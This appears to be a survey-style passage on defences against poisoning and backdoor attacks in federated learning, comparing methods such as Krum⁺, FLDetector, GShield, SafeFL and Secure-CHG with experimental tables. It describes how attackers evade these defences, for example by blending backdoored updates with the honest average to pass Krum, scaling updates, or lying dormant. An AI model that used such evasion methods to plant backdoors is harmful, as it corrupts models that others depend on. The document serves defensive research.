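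CRFL (2021) alters every new global model instead of deciding whether to keep it. The server limits the length of the model's parameter vector and adds random noise. To classify an input after training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes their most common answer. A weak attack changes the parameters by less than the noise does, so the answer stays the same. CRFL can therefore certify, for each input, how strong an attack would have to be to change the answer. More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that such certificates cover only backdoors of limited magnitude.

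### After training

FLCert (2022) also relies on a vote. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model with each group and lets the models vote on every input. If the groups do not overlap, a malicious client can corrupt only one model. Suppose that 17 of 21 models classify a picture as a bird and four as a car. Six malicious clients could at most change the result to 11 against ten, so the answer is certain to stay the same, but a seventh could reverse it. Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, report that an earlier method of this kind certified 88% accuracy on digits with 20 malicious clients among 1,000. The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data.

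Once the model is in use, the attacker has to show it the trigger to benefit from the attack. FLForensics (2024) starts from a misclassified input that somebody has reported. The server uses stored models and updates to estimate how far each client pushed the model towards the wrong answer. If that answer is "bird", honest clients with many bird photographs will also have pushed the model towards it, so the method compares each client's influence on the reported image with its influence on a normal bird picture.

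FedRecover (2022) repairs the model after the server has identified malicious clients. It repeats the training on the server without them, estimating most of the honest clients' updates from stored ones and only occasionally asking the clients for exact updates. Ordinary retraining would be simpler, but it would require as much work from the honest clients as the original training. If the server has missed a malicious client, the repaired model may still contain the backdoor.

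Both methods require a lot of storage. For the digit network, a complete record of 50 clients over 626 rounds takes about 208 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting this record.

### Hammer and Anvil

In a paper that first appeared in September 2025 and was later revised, Fenaux and colleagues give the clearest argument for combining two phases, robust aggregation during training and fine-tuning afterwards. Krum and similar aggregation rules work best when the average malicious update is far from the average honest one, because the malicious updates then stand out. Fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on clean data, works best when the two averages are close, because the backdoor has then changed the model only slightly.

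If the first defence stops every attack with D above 3 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with D below 4, no attack can succeed. If fine-tuning works only below 2, attacks with D between 2 and 3 still succeed. The paper claims that the combination must defeat any attack "given the right set of parameters". This holds only if the two ranges overlap, which the authors test by experiment but do not prove. A single distance may also be too simple a measure, since two updates equally far from the honest average can carry backdoors of different strength.

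Their attacker is stronger than most. It knows the defence and all its settings, and sees the honest updates before it sends its own. Against Krum it proceeds as follows:

1. All malicious clients send the same update, which lowers their Krum scores.
2. They mix their backdoored update with the honest average, U = α · U(backdoored) + (1 − α) · U(honest), and choose α so that Krum still selects the result.

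With one malicious client among 20, Krum selected the malicious update in every round, and α stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. About half of each selected update was therefore the average of all the honest clients' work, whereas the update Krum normally selects reflects only one client's work. The backdoored model was also more accurate on its ordinary task, reaching 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 70% when Krum blocked an ordinary backdoor attack.

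The other attacks do not require knowledge of the honest updates. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker scales its own to that limit. With eight malicious clients, this worked at every limit that Fenaux and colleagues tried, although the strictest limits reduced accuracy by up to 20%. The third target was the median of means, which is in effect bucketing followed by a median. Defeating it took two malicious clients. Their very large updates pulled their groups' averages far to one side, which shifted the median slightly in every parameter.

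For the second part, Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, reaching more than 300 times the base rate at its peak. On federated models, this destroyed accuracy and failed to remove the backdoor until they also limited the length of each gradient. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data. The trigger was a small patch, and all 20 clients had similar data and took part in every round.

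| First defence | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 4 malicious | 8 malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 94% | 92% | 99% | 79–82% |
| Krum | 12% | 11% | 19% | 36% | 75–76% |
| Length limit | 17% | 40% | 68% | 84% | about 84% |
| Median of means | 5% | 85% | 97% | 91% | 79–82% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate against Krum was at least 97% in every case. Krum did not block the backdoor, but it forced the attacker to stay close to the honest average, which left the backdoor weak enough for fine-tuning to remove. The median of means allowed a larger shift, and the same fine-tuning failed when two clients were malicious.

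Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its success rate is below 50%. By that standard, Krum with fine-tuning, which they call Krum⁺, defeated the attack every time, though a trigger that works in 36% of cases may still be useful to an attacker. They report that Krum⁺ lost no more than about four points of accuracy compared with Krum under attack. Limiting the length of updates gave about eight points more accuracy than Krum⁺ and kept the attack's success rate below 50% when one or two clients were malicious.

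The result also depends on how much clean data the server has. With 500 images instead of 2,000, Krum⁺ still removed every backdoor, but its accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. The other combinations removed more backdoors than they had with 2,000 images, probably because overfitting to a small dataset erases much of what a model has learned, including the backdoor. On handwritten digits, training on the server's 2,400 images alone gave 94.7% accuracy, less than three points below the weakest result for Krum⁺, so the clients' data added little.

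Krum⁺ also remained effective when the clients' data was uneven, and against seven existing attacks, though one of these failed even without a defence. Fine-tuning alone failed against four of the seven. In a separate test, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an attack designed to survive it from 95.5% to 35.7%. Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attack is already adapted to both parts of Krum⁺, because it sends the largest update that Krum will accept. Their argument does not cover an attacker who stays within Krum's limit and also trains the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They suspect that their attack would also defeat MESAS, but could not test this because the MESAS code is not public.

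### Grouping, evaluation and voting

Mazetto and Zarpelão combine three phases in one design. The server divides the clients into random groups, usually of three, and calculates a global model for each group. Every client receives all the models, tests them on its own data and continues training from the best one. After the last round, the models vote on each input.

Leaving out either the evaluation or the vote made the results worse in every test. With all three parts and 50 clients, the score on digits stayed above 0.8 (out of 1) when 90% of clients had mislabelled all their data or set every parameter to zero. With Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, the score stayed above 0.8 only when up to about 20% of clients did this.

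The results with 90% malicious clients are hard to explain. Nearly three quarters of the groups would contain no honest client, so their models should win the vote. Mazetto and Zarpelão expect clients to discard poor models during training, but every group's model counts in the final vote. Their argument for the vote holds only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. When malicious clients deliberately continued from the worst model, performance held up until about half of the clients were malicious.

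All four attacks they tested were meant to lower accuracy, the one thing clients check. None was a backdoor with a trigger. A backdoored model can be the most accurate on clean data, as the attack on Krum showed. Honest clients in every group would then adopt it as their starting point, so the backdoor could spread from one group to the others before the vote. FLCert avoids this because its groups never exchange models.

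### Whether another phase helps

A later check can catch what an earlier one missed, but, as with several metrics in one phase, the error rates multiply only if the errors are independent. Krum⁺ may offer a better reason to combine phases, since evading its first part forced the attacker to send something that the second part could handle. In the design of Mazetto and Zarpelão, however, a backdoor that preserves accuracy passes the evaluation, which may make it more likely to reach the vote.

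Every additional phase also has its own requirements.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| FL-PBM | protected hardware on every client |
| FLIP | extra training by enough honest clients |
| BaFFLe | honest voters and about 20 extra models per selected client |
| FLCert | enough clients to train many separate models |
| FLForensics and FedRecover | stored updates from individual clients |
| Krum⁺ | individual updates and clean data on the server |
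| Mazetto and Zarpelão | every group's model sent to every client in each round |

Some of these requirements conflict. A server that uses secure aggregation can run FLIP and BaFFLe but not Krum⁺. Krum would also undo much of FLIP's benefit, because it discards most of the honest clients' updates, which FLIP relies on to counter the backdoor.

Checks at different phases can also miss the same attacks. FL-PBM looks for a pattern that the poisoned images have in common, FLIP reconstructs a patch, and Krum⁺ was tested on either a patch or a pattern blended into the whole image. A server could combine all three and still have no evidence that it would stop a backdoor triggered by green cars. Of these methods, only BaFFLe was tested on a trigger of that kind, the striped background.

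## Checks that change over the training run, 2022 to 2026

Most of the defences described so far treat every round of training the same way. Some designs instead divide the training run into phases with different checks, or use earlier rounds to predict what later ones should look like.

### Why one threshold does not suit every round

Updates are usually long at the start of training and shorten as the model approaches an optimum. If honest updates typically have length 10 in the first rounds and 0.5 in the last, a fixed limit of 12 eventually lets an attacker send an update 24 times as long as a typical honest one. A limit of 0.6 would prevent this but would shorten almost every honest update early on. FLAME solves this part of the problem by using each round's median length as its limit.

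Directions change as well. Suppose that each honest update combines a part of length c that all clients share with an individual part of length s in a random direction. In a large model, the cosine similarity between two such updates is about

c² / (c² + s²)

Early in training, c might be 3 and s might be 1, which gives a similarity of 0.9. Near convergence, the clients have little left to learn in common, so c might drop to 0.1 while s stays at 1, and the similarity falls to 0.01. A server that required a similarity of at least 0.5 would keep all the honest clients at first and exclude all of them by the end.

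Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that existing defences fail near convergence, a problem they call late-stage failure. In their analysis, all updates shrink towards zero, and defences can no longer use distance or angle to detect an attacker who keeps its updates equally short.

If every update became a hundred times shorter, Krum would still rank them in the same order and the angles between them would not change, so smaller updates alone do not weaken these checks. The checks depend on the size of the malicious deviation relative to the spread among honest updates, and *A Little Is Enough* showed that an attacker can hide within that spread in any round. Late rounds do help an attacker in other ways. The shared direction has faded, so the server has less to compare an update with. Honest updates are also small and partly cancel out, which allowed Bagdasaryan and colleagues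 to replace the global model with a single scaled update.

To demonstrate the failure, Che and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. Multi-Krum's protection deteriorated after about 20 rounds, and over rounds 21 to 50 the attack succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 47% under plain averaging. But the attackers used ordinary label flipping throughout training, so the experiment does not test an attacker who waits for convergence and then matches the length of honest updates.

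### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector (2022) compares each client with its own past. When the global model moves a little, an honest client's gradient should also change a little, in a way that the server can roughly predict:

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t − 1) + H · (G(t) − G(t − 1))

Here gᵢ(t − 1) is the gradient that client i sent in the previous round and G(t) is the global model in round t. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server has no data from which to calculate H, so it estimates one matrix for all clients from recent changes in the global model and the combined gradient. It then judges the clients in three steps:

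1. It measures the distance between each client's prediction and what the client actually sent, and divides these errors by their sum.
2. It averages each client's share of the error over a window of recent rounds to get a suspicion score.
3. It tests whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits them into two clusters with k-means and treats the cluster with the higher average as malicious.

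Suppose a model has one parameter and H is 2. A client last sent a gradient of 1.0, and the global parameter has since fallen by 0.1, so the predicted gradient is 1.0 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. An honest client might send 0.85, an error of 0.05, while an attacker that sends −1 has an error of 1.8. The server divides each error by the sum of the errors, so the scores stay comparable when all updates shrink.

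FLDetector looks for inconsistent updates, but some attacks don't produce them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), who developed FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, point out that a client can poison its data and then follow the training program exactly. Its updates are then as predictable as any other client's, so they conclude that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning. This gap is serious because data poisoning may be the more common threat.

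FLANDERS (2023) forecasts all clients together. It arranges their models in a matrix Θ with one row per parameter and one column per client, and treats the sequence of matrices as a time series:

Θ(t) ≈ A · Θ(t − 1) · B

The matrix A describes how parameters influence one another from round to round, and B does the same for clients. The server estimates both from earlier rounds and treats a client as suspicious if its column is far from the forecast. For the digit network, A would have about 2.8 trillion entries, so in practice the method can use only a small sample of the parameters. As with FLDetector, a client that has trained on the same poisoned data from the start is easy to forecast, so the method may miss it.

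### Learning from the early rounds

A server can also use the first rounds to learn what honest behaviour looks like. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, simply assume that no client attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these safe rounds the server proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the last layer of each client's gradient and calculates the cosine similarities between clients.
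2. It divides the clients into two clusters with k-means and keeps the larger, denser one.
3. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster.

At the end it averages these figures to get a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In every later round it keeps a client only if its similarity score simᵢ satisfies

|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed cut-off. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, for example, the server accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

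Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. Malicious clients relabelled one class as another. The table shows the share of the attacked class that the model still classified correctly on CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic. The other defences were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

| Safe rounds | GShield, 10% malicious | Best other defence, 10% malicious | GShield, 25% malicious | Best other defence, 25% malicious |
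|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 80% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 75% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 88% | 75% | 62% | 2.4% |

GShield's advantage with 25% malicious clients was very large, but it was smaller on images. With five safe rounds and the same share of malicious clients, a model trained with GShield on pictures of clothing classified 92% of the attacked class correctly, compared with 89% for one trained with the trimmed mean.

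Malicious clients joined these experiments only after the safe rounds had ended, so the assumption GShield depends on was guaranteed to hold. The experiments do not show what happens if an attacker is present from the start and influences μ and σ. A longer safe period did not help on the network data, although it should have given a better estimate.

As in Auror, k-means splits off a smaller group even when every client is honest, so hospitals with rare patients could fall outside the normal range before any attack has begun. The normal range also stays fixed after the safe rounds. If honest clients' similarities fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as the model converges, a server that accepts only 0.4 to 0.8 will exclude most of those clients. The image experiments ended after 50 rounds, roughly when the model converged, so they were unlikely to reveal this problem.

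Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, use the early rounds to make test data. Their method, SafeFL, does not assume that these rounds are free of attackers:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models with k-means and averages only the largest cluster. It stores the resulting global models.
2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the stored history. Starting from the model of one round, 15 training steps on these examples should lead to something close to the model 15 rounds later.
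3. In each later round, it measures the loss of every client's model on the artificial examples. One version keeps the clients with a loss at or below the median. The other clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster.

The artificial examples only have to give honest and malicious models different losses, so they need not look like the clients' data. Using them avoids the need for a root dataset, which FLTrust requires, but takes up to 22.4 gigabytes of extra storage.

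The main tests used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious in every round. The table shows the share of clients that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLDetector | FLAME | SafeFL, clustered losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Untargeted, fitted to the trimmed mean | 96% | 78% | 100% |
| Scaled backdoor | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Split trigger | 89% | 82% | 100% |
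| Scaled backdoor and split trigger together | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Adaptive untargeted attack | 85% | 77% | 95% |

FLDetector excluded about a third of the clients when all of them were honest. It also had trouble when malicious clients used different attacks at once. Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure, since a method that flags nobody still classifies 70% of clients correctly when 30% are malicious. FLDetector appears to have missed every malicious client in one test on STL-10, another set of photographs, where its accuracy was exactly 70%.

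That reading needs correcting, because the paper seems to have swapped the labels of its two error rates. With 30% of clients malicious, the reported accuracies match the error rates only if the "false positive" column gives the share of malicious clients that a method missed.

The median version of SafeFL has a larger inconsistency. It rejects half of the clients in every round, so it can classify at most 80% of them correctly when 30% are malicious, and only about 50% when none are. The paper reports 89% to 95% for the main CIFAR-10 tests, which the rule as described cannot produce. The clustering version does not have this problem.

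SafeFL's later checks also depend heavily on the first 25 rounds, which were less than 2% of the training run. When Dou and colleagues changed only the clustering algorithm in step 1, accuracy against the split trigger fell from 100% to 72%. An attacker who fooled the early clustering could therefore corrupt the test data that the server uses for the rest of training.

### Strict early or strict late?

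Two designs switch between checks but apply the stricter one at opposite stages of training. *DeFL*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, builds on research into critical learning periods, which shows that poor data in the first rounds can damage a neural network in ways that later training cannot repair. DeFL therefore removes suspicious clients during these periods and only reduces their weight afterwards.

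To find critical rounds, the server estimates how much one training step on each layer changes a client's loss, which is about −η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the layer's gradient. The server sums these estimates over all layers and averages the sums over clients. A round is critical if the result has grown by at least 5% since the previous round.

The same layer values serve to find malicious clients. For each layer, the server marks the clients whose values are outliers. It first looks for clients that are outliers in every layer. If it finds none, it requires one layer fewer, and continues until it has flagged at least one client. Outside critical rounds, a client's weight is

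p = a / (a + b)

where a is one plus the number of rounds in which the client passed, and b is one plus the number in which the server flagged it. (The paper's printed formula does not make the weights add up to one, so an implementation has to rescale them.)

Yan and colleagues tested DeFL on very uneven data with 32 of 128 clients per round, four of them malicious. Against four untargeted attacks, it caught 97% to 100% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, when attackers knew the honest updates, the study's measure of attack damage was 7 to 10 for DeFL, 13 to 18 for FLDetector, and 34 to 41 for Multi-Krum.

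These results do not show that critical periods matter much for the defence. When Yan and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to as much as 50%, fewer rounds counted as critical, but accuracy did not fall significantly. Most of the protection may come from the layer-by-layer detector and the gradual weights. The detector also has to flag at least one client in every round, even when there is no attack.

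Secure-CHG, a defence by Che and colleagues, uses ordinary filters early in training and a different kind of evidence later. In the early rounds, the server excludes clients whose updates point more than 90 degrees away from the average. It then compares last-layer gradients, keeps a running record of how typical each client looks, and excludes the least typical quarter. With ten clients, two of them malicious, this removes at least one honest client in every early round.

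The server switches to the late stage if the average improvement in the loss over recent rounds is almost zero, or if the latest improvement is less than half that average. A single slow round can therefore trigger the switch, for example if the loss has been falling by 0.10 per round and then falls by only 0.04. The server stays in the late stage unless the loss later rises by more than 0.1 in a single round.

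In the late stage, each client's evidence is

xₖ = hₖ · gₖ

where gₖ is its last-layer gradient and hₖ, called hardness, is its training loss. Che and colleagues expect malicious clients to have a persistently high loss, because their poisoned examples conflict with the main task. The server rates any group S of clients by

U(S) = ‖x̄‖² − ‖x̄(S) − x̄‖²

with x̄ as the average over all clients and x̄(S) as the average over the group. A client's contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a participant adds to every possible group. Che and colleagues derived a formula that avoids trying all the groups. Clients with very low contributions get no weight.

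The table shows the averages for rounds 21 to 50 in the experiment with relabelled dogs.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on dogs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 20% | 60% |
| Median | 35% | 28% | 60% |
| Early filters throughout | 33% | 36% | 61% |
| Contribution scores throughout | 67% | 0.01% | 53% |
| Secure-CHG | 19% | 50% | 60% |

The combination did much better than either part alone, which is the best evidence here for changing checks during training. In a separate backdoor test, it reduced attack success from 23% to 9%. On medical images it made a negligible difference, reducing attack success from 9.5% to 8.9%, because the attack hardly worked even without a defence.

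Contribution scores alone were worse than no defence. Che and colleagues explain that malicious clients gain high scores early if nothing filters them out. The formula suggests another reason. If eight honest clients have a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, and two malicious ones have a loss of 2 and a gradient of −1, the values of x are 0.1 and −2. The average across all ten clients is −0.32, which is in the attackers' direction. A group of four honest clients gets a rating of −0.07. Adding a fifth honest client leaves the rating unchanged, but adding a malicious one raises it to 0.10. High loss makes a malicious client easier to detect, but also gives it more influence over the standard the server uses to judge every client.

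Clients also report their own losses, and the server has no data to check them against, so an attacker can report 0.1 as the other clients do. Even an honestly reported loss may stop revealing an attacker once the model has learned the poisoned examples, because the attacker's loss on them is then low. An honest hospital with unusual patients, however, may have a high loss throughout training. Che and colleagues leave this last problem to future work.

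### An alarm that decides when to filter

Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, object to defences that exclude clients in rounds without attacks, which are probably most rounds in practice. Their method, CustodianFL, filters only after an alarm:

1. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each client's model and the previous global model, and between the client's model and the one it sent before. If any similarity is below a threshold, typically 0.5, the alarm goes off.
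2. The server then measures each model's distance from the previous global model and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances. It removes every model whose distance exceeds μ + λσ.

To save time, both steps normally use only the second-to-last layer. For one small network this means comparing 7,936 parameters instead of about 1.2 million. The server can also give clients a cryptographic proof that it ran the checks correctly. Producing the proof takes 33 to 100 seconds and verifying it takes three milliseconds.

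Han and colleagues call the second step a three-sigma rule, after the convention that values more than three standard deviations from the mean are outliers, but their default is λ = 0.5. A true three-sigma rule could not flag any of the ten clients in their standard test, because no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If the six honest clients all have the same value and the four malicious ones share a higher value, the malicious ones are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

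The low setting catches them but also excludes many honest clients. About 31% of a normal distribution lies more than half a standard deviation above its mean, so a false alarm would make the server discard nearly a third of its honest updates. The alarm therefore has to be accurate. In tests with random weights and scaled backdoors, it was right at least 93% of the time at a threshold of 0.5.

Those attacks change the model drastically. If an update is at right angles to the global model and a tenth as long, the similarity between the client's model and the global model is 0.995. Such an update would have to be more than 1.73 times as long as the global model to bring the similarity below 0.5. An attacker who makes small changes would probably never set off the alarm, so the second step would never run.

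Han and colleagues also designed a version to defend against attackers who know the method. Since every client receives the global model, an attacker can use it to predict the outcome of the check. This version therefore compares clients with a reference that the server calculates from the current round's models using Multi-Krum. The reference may be harder to predict, but the check no longer uses information from earlier rounds.

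### Dormant and intermittent attackers

A dormant attacker behaves honestly for many rounds and then strikes. Whether this helps depends on what the server remembers about each client.

| Method | Record of each client | What a long honest period gains the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | prediction errors over a window of rounds | a low score when the attack begins |
| DeFL | all earlier verdicts | a high weight outside critical rounds |
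| CustodianFL, standard version | the client's previous model | nothing if the change is abrupt |
| SafeFL and GShield | none that affects later decisions | nothing directly |
| Secure-CHG | running average of contributions | some weight after the attack begins |

Suppose FLDetector averages over ten rounds and nine honest clients each have a prediction error of 1. A tenth client has the same error for nine rounds, then attacks in the tenth, and its error jumps to 11. Its share of the total error in that round is 55%, but its average over the window is only 14.5%, compared with 9.5% for each of the others. After ten rounds of attack, the averages would be 55% and 5%. The server may detect the smaller gap, but the evidence is much weaker in the first round of the attack, and one round may be enough for the attacker.

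DeFL's record changes even more slowly because old verdicts count as much as new ones. In its experiments, a client takes part in about 50 of the 200 rounds. If the client passes 40 times and the server then flags it ten times in a row outside critical periods, its weight is still 41/52, or 79%.

In Secure-CHG, the server updates each client's reputation every round by multiplying it by 0.9 and adding a tenth of the client's latest contribution. A client with an above-average reputation gets some weight regardless of its current contribution. With ten clients, the average reputation is 0.10, so a client that has built up 0.15 and then contributes nothing falls to 0.135, 0.122, 0.109 and 0.098 over the next four rounds. It could therefore influence three more rounds after the server has scored its contribution at zero. Che and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the defence and builds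 up trust first, but none of their experiments includes one.

The closest tests come from other papers. GShield's attackers all start late, but they wait only the 5 to 15 rounds the defence needs to learn its baseline, so the delay helps the server. Han and colleagues attacked CustodianFL in 40 randomly chosen rounds out of 100, and its accuracy stayed close to that of training without attacks. This suggests that it can withstand intermittent attacks, but the test does not cover an attacker who chooses the rounds deliberately or drifts slowly. In the standard version, each accepted model becomes part of the reference for the next round, so a client that changes a little at a time is never far from its own previous model, a weakness BaFFLe shares.

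Dou and colleagues reject permanent exclusion for a related reason. A malicious client may attack in only some rounds, and the server sometimes flags honest clients, so SafeFL ignores only the flagged client's current update and judges the client afresh in the next round. An attacker therefore gains nothing by delaying its attack, but being caught does not limit its participation in later rounds.

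Any record of a client's history also requires the client to keep the same identity and return often, which rules out most large phone deployments. FLDetector, for example, needs a client's previous update, which is of little use if the client last took part hundreds of rounds ago. Han and colleagues suggest using the previous global model instead when a client's record is too old. FedMAST's historical features partly avoid the problem because they describe earlier accepted updates in general rather than those of a particular client.

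An attacker can also erase a bad record by opening a new account. In DeFL, a client that the server has flagged in 30 of 40 rounds has a weight of 11/42, or 26%. If the attacker returns under a new name and the server flags it immediately, its weight outside critical rounds is 1/3, or 33%.

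## What common tests and deployment conditions show, 2022 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defences in settings they chose. Other groups have since tested many defences under the same conditions, or asked whether the usual test conditions resemble a real deployment.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Many experiments make 20% of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar and co-authors argued in 2022 that compromising so many devices in a large system would cost far too much, and that simple defences needing little computation are enough against realistic numbers. Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar, tested a larger system by training a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 clients per round. When 20% of clients were malicious, equivalent to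 about 60,000 compromised devices, the untargeted attack of Fang and colleagues did serious damage. Below 2% it had no effect, even with plain averaging. In the 2022 experiments, which used other datasets, a share of 0.01% still had some effect on plain averaging.

If 2% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 contains one of them on average. If 0.01% are malicious, the attacker has 30 devices, which together would take part only seven or eight times in the 1,500 rounds of the Stack Overflow experiment.

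The 2022 argument is weaker for backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight malicious clients among 80,000, which is also 0.01%. An attacker who can register fake accounts doesn't need to break into anyone's phone. In a group of ten hospitals, a single hostile member is 10% of the clients. The attack on the Stack Overflow model was also designed to get past robust rules. A client that sent an enormous update could still overwrite a plain average, so even a very large system needs some limit on update length. The argument is most convincing for untargeted attacks on large phone deployments that have such a limit.

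### Six weaknesses in fifty papers

Khan and colleagues also surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six common weaknesses in how their authors had tested them.

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests only on MNIST digits | about 30% |
| Identically distributed client data | about 50% |
| Slow training, with one step per round | about 40% |
| No cross-device test | 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
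| No results for individual clients | 96% |

They then retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. When 20% of clients were malicious, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1% on digits but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. A defence may therefore do well on digits only because the task is easy.

Slow training gives the attacker more rounds to do harm. When clients took one step per round for 2,000 rounds, the attack reduced accuracy on digits from 96% to 81%. With longer local training, the model needed only 50 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 98% to 96%. Testing with slow training can therefore make a defence look worse than it is, whereas the other five weaknesses mostly make it look better.

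The way researchers create non-IID data also affects the results. Fang and colleagues divided clients into groups that each had more examples of one class, and clients within a group had similar data. Drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, makes individual clients differ and gives them datasets of very different sizes. On pictures of clothing with the strongest skew, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with grouped data and 86% with Dirichlet data without an attack. Under attack, its accuracy was 75% with grouped data and 59% with Dirichlet data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stronger attack reduced accuracy on the Dirichlet data to 51%.

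FLDetector predicts each client's next update and looks for large errors. To evade it, Khan and colleagues had malicious clients calculate the same prediction and add a harmful change about as large as the typical prediction error for an honest client. They tried 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and malicious share. According to their results table, some malicious clients escaped detection in 30 combinations, including 20 in which all of them did. In one test on digits with 20% malicious clients, FLDetector excluded 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

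FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates, raised accuracy on digits from 80% to 91%, one point below the original. On CIFAR-10 it ended 19 points below the original. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch for 40 rounds with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. Short retraining may therefore be the better choice when training converges quickly, and it does not require FedRecover's large store of past updates.

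### Rankings that change with the training method

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on digits and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In each round, clients took one step under the first method and several under the second before the server combined their work. The table shows accuracy on non-IID digits, averaged over attacks that manipulate updates.

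| Defence | One step per round | Several steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.0% | 56.5% |
| FLTrust | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| FoolsGold | 81.1% | 41.5% |
| FLAME | 55.0% | 70.9% |
| Median | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSight | 35.8% | 67.2% |

FoolsGold ranked second, behind FLTrust, when clients took single steps, but second from last when they took several. With single steps, eight of the 17 defences did worse than plain averaging. FLTrust was the most consistent, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which most of the other defences did not have.

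The more damaging attack also differed between datasets. On digits, the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy from 95% to 58%, a larger drop than random noise caused. On CIFAR-10, they reduced it only from 71% to 70%, while random noise reduced it to 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula for the size of the shift gave values that were too small for CIFAR-10.

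This result is an average over 17 defences, several of which random noise defeats easily, so it does not necessarily contradict Khan and colleagues' view that noise is a naive test. A defence may stop noise completely and still fail against an attack tailored to it, so anyone choosing a defence should look at its worst result rather than its average.

### Repeated attacks and single attacks

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on backdoors. Its main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, with 30 clients per round. One client in ten was malicious, and the attacks began after the model had converged. In a repeated attack, which lasted 300 rounds, malicious clients poisoned their updates whenever the server happened to select them. In a single attack, they took part in only one round and scaled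 up their updates. The table shows the attack success rate for a fixed patch.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, repeated | CIFAR-10, single | FEMNIST, repeated | FEMNIST, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 99% | 65% | 88% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 0.8% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Limit on length | 49% | 0% | 67% | 0.5% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

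On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean worked better against scaled updates, and Krum worked better against a repeated attack. Scaled updates are extreme in many parameters, so the trimmed mean removes them. But they also resemble one another, and Dao and colleagues think this led Krum to select them. The updates in a repeated attack are only slightly unusual, and the trimmed mean failed to remove most of their effect. An operator who tested only one of these attacks would choose the wrong rule for the other.

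Detectors' results depended even more on the dataset. The table covers the repeated attack. "Caught" is the share of malicious updates that the detector excluded, and "correct" is the share of excluded updates that were malicious.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, correct | FEMNIST, caught | FEMNIST, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 83% | 26% | 26% |
| DeepSight | 10% | 7% | 94% | 58% |
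| FLAME | 12% | 4% | 69% | 14% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 40% | 21% | 11% |

In tests by Dao and colleagues, Multi-Krum performed best on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight performed best on FEMNIST. However, they gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. FLAME did worse on CIFAR-10 than excluding clients at random, because at least one client in ten was malicious in the rounds that were counted.

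Nearly every defence failed against IBA, an attack that trains its trigger to suit the model. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 100% against plain averaging and most of the defences. However, the trigger already worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because it exploits weaknesses in the clean model. Removing malicious updates cannot correct those weaknesses, so no exclusion method could fully prevent the attack.

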